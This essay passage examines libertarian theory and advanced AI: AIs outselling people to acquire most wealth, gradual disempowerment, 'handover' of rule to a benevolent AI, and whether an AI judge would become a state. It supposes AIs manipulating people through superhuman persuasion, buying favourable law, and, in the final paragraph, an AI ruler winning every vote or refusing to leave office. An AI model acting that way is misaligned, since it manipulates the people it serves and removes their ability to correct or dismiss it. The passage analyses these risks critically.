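AIs could end up owning nearly everything without stealing anything. Critics of libertarianism argue that an AI much better at selling than people are at resisting would offer them one attractive deal after another, perhaps cash today for shares that will be worth far more later. If bad bargains cost people 3 per cent of their remaining share of the world's wealth each year, they would lose half of it in about 23 years and more than 95 per cent in a century. Each sale would be voluntary, so on libertarian principles nobody would have been wronged.

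Defenders of property rights can reasonably reply that people could hire AI advisers to warn them about bad deals, and that the law could treat extreme persuasion as a kind of fraud. Some would go further and give every living person a tradable share of all unclaimed resources, including those in space, before AIs could claim them. People who cared about the distant future could then keep their shares. But advisers help only if they are loyal and at least as clever as the sellers. The surest protection would be to forbid people to sell their shares, but that would remove part of what libertarians mean by ownership.

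Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work, companies no longer need employees. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as some oil-funded governments neglect theirs. These changes can also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the law in ways that make people matter even less.

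Abolishing the state would not remove this danger, because in Friedman's model courts offer whatever law their customers will pay for. If AIs held 99 per cent of the wealth, they could outbid people for the rules about property. They might buy a rule that land belongs to whoever uses it most productively, or one that lets waste heat from their data centres ruin a neighbour's crops.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks the closest precedent for what AI could do is the cultural devastation that colonialism inflicted on indigenous societies. American history shows that people can lose land they legally own. In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots and opening much of the rest to settlers. By 1934 Native Americans' holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Libertarians can fairly blame the government, which imposed the division and took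 much of the land. But many families also lost their plots through sales, debts and unpaid taxes, in a legal system designed by others.

The argument is less convincing if AIs never own anything. Human shareholders would then own the AI companies, and the danger would be that a few people became enormously rich while the rest became poor. Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions, which could help with that. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might therefore make AIs less likely to attack people but more likely to outbid them.

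### An AI as ruler

Some people think that AI will end up in control whatever anyone does, and hope that it will rule well. One suggestion is that a superintelligent AI could govern a stateless society impartially, since it would have no relatives to favour and no use for bribes. A related idea, known as handover, is that humanity should let a benevolent AI direct its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask an AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks what role most people's consent would play.

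Handover is more than a fringe idea. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, according to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Amodei has rejected the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that the AI companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

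An impartial AI judge might decide thousands of small claims from a factory leak for a few cents each, which would make them worth bringing. It could also ignore which side had the stronger protection agency. But being impartial would not settle how much solvent a factory may leak, or how much risk a laboratory may impose on a city. Nozick could not derive such limits from people's rights, so the AI would have to choose them, and it would then be making law as well as applying it.

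Whether such an AI would be a state depends on whether people could refuse its services. If they could cancel their subscriptions and hire another judge, it would be an unusually good arbitrator in a society like Friedman's. But if it was far more capable than its competitors, it might soon become the dominant protection agency that Nozick predicted. If it had the final say over everyone in a territory and shut down rival judges, it would be a state by Rothbard's definition, even if it funded itself from investments and collected no taxes. Unanimous consent would matter to a libertarian, but if even one person refused, the AI's rule would be compulsory for that person.

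Somebody would also need the power to dismiss the AI. If its developer held that power, the developer could threaten to use it before an important case, and the AI would no longer be impartial. If nobody held it, Hayek's process of trial and error could never correct a mistake in the AI's aims. People could vote every few years on whether to keep the AI, but a persuasive enough AI might win every time. If it lost, it would still have to agree to leave. Human rulers leave office after losing an election partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying them, but an AI that ran its own police and courts would not need anyone's obedience.
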